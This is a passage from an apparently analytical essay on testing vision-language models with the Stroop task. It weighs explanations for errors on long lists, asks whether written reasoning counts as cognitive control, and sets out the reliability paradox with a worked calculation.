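The distinction between soft and hard constraints does not separate models from people very well, because people would show no Stroop effect if they could suppress the word completely. In the network that Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland built to explain the human effect, the instruction supports the colour pathway, but the ignored word still has some influence. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* attributes this support to a task representation that simulated prefrontal neurons keep active. Control in this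 sense is a lasting advantage for the relevant pathway. In a transformer, the instruction stays in the prompt and could have a similar effect at every step, although the effect may be too weak on a long list.

Luo and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar data. They interpret the conflict effects in their 108 models as evidence for a limited form of human-like executive function, and compare the models with people who have little time to respond. Accuracy scores alone don't justify either interpretation, because a model with weak control could make the same errors as one that sometimes follows the wrong instruction.

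The first of at least three other explanations for the failures on long lists is a limit on how much the models can take in from an image. The results with strings of X make poor colour vision unlikely, and the task needs only colour names. In tests reported in The Decoder's *Researchers introduce ColorBench to test color understanding in vision language models*, large models were only moderately good at giving exact colour values but better at recognising colours. But a list of 40 coloured words contains 40 words to process as well as 40 inks, and 40 identical strings add much less. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) attributes many failures on large inputs to limits on how much information attention heads can pass on accurately. Neutral words would create nearly the same load as colour words, so the difference in accuracy between the two at 40 words is a better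 measure of conflict than the total drop in accuracy.

The model may also have had too little training on the task. Patel regards any improvement from more training as a skill specific to that task, not general control. But people also show less interference after they practise naming ink colours, so improvement with practice does not by itself show that control is missing. It would be more informative to test whether the training transfers. Researchers could train a model on long lists of coloured words and then test it on a different conflict, such as identifying which digit is printed larger when a 2 is printed larger than a 9. If the training helped with both tasks, the model would have learned something more general than how to name ink colours.

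The instructions may also have been too weak. Claude had received no instructions when it made three errors on ten words, so that result does not show how it would respond to clear ones, although EurekAlert! presents it as evidence that recognising the Stroop test is not enough to do it well. The wording of the prompt made a very large difference to Qwen2-VL's performance on single words. Researchers could repeat "name the ink, not the word" after every five items and, as a control, repeat an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead. If only the instruction restored accuracy, the model could resolve the conflict but was not keeping to the goal. That would support part of Patel and colleagues' argument, since keeping to a goal is part of executive control.

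### Is written reasoning a way to avoid the test?

Patel considers both written reasoning and code ways of avoiding the test. This is fair for code, since a program can find the ink colour without processing the word.

Written reasoning is different because the model still has to get the colour from its own processing of the image. If it writes "the word says RED but the ink is blue", it has already had to separate the ink colour from the word. Any interference may show up in that reasoning instead of the final answer. If the colours in the reasoning are correct, the model may have to do little more than copy them into the final list, so researchers should score those colours too.

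Whether reasoning counts as control also depends on the purpose of the test. Reasoning should be off when measuring how strongly a word affects a model's immediate answer, and on when testing whether the whole system can keep to an instruction. In the human theory, too, control comes from a separate process that supports the weaker pathway, so Patel's objection that such methods are "bolted onto a base model" is not a good reason to exclude them.

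Letting a model reason through each item would not make its mechanism the same as a person's. The comparison would be clearer if people also had to reason aloud, for example by saying "word red, ink blue" for every item. Researchers could then compare how much this reduces errors in people and in models.

### A reliable average can hide unreliable differences

Nearly everyone shows a Stroop effect, which makes it tempting to use the size of the effect to measure how well one person controls their attention. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) call the problem with this the *reliability paradox*. An effect can be very dependable on average because people differ little from one another, but those small differences are then hard to measure. The reliability of a score is:

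reliability = variance of people's true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of measurement error)

Suppose the average effect is 80 milliseconds, people's true effects have a standard deviation of 15, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 20. With 100 people, the standard error of the average is 2.5 milliseconds, so the effect clearly exists. But the reliability of individual scores is only 225 / (225 + 400) = 0.36. If someone scores 105 milliseconds, or 25 above average, the best estimate of their true effect is only 9 above average.

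Low reliability also lowers the measured correlation between tests. If people's control in two tasks had a true correlation of 0.6 and each score had a reliability of 0.36, the expected correlation between the scores would be only about 0.22. A weak correlation between people's scores on two interference tests is therefore poor evidence that the tests measure different abilities. Luo and colleagues added their harder version of the Stroop test partly because such versions produce larger differences between people.

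Models differ from one another much more than people do, and a model that always picks its most probable answer will usually give the same answer again. Both can make models' scores look very reliable. In Hou and colleagues' study, reliability was at least 0.87 for 12 of the 13 tests. However, the researchers calculated this from overall performance scores and did not use differences between conditions, partly because such differences tend to be unreliable.

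Repeating the same prompts also misses the error that comes from the choice of wording, which could completely change a model's rank in Wang's test. A better check is to split the wordings randomly into two halves, rank the models on each half and see whether the rankings agree.

Even a reliable score may not measure the same thing in models as in people. Psychologists use digit span and *n*-back tests to measure working memory in people. The correlation between scores on the two tests was 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in the models. The models' scores on both tests had reliabilities of at least 0.97, so measurement error cannot explain the weak correlation. Repeating digits and comparing letters may have little in common for a model that has the whole sequence in its prompt.
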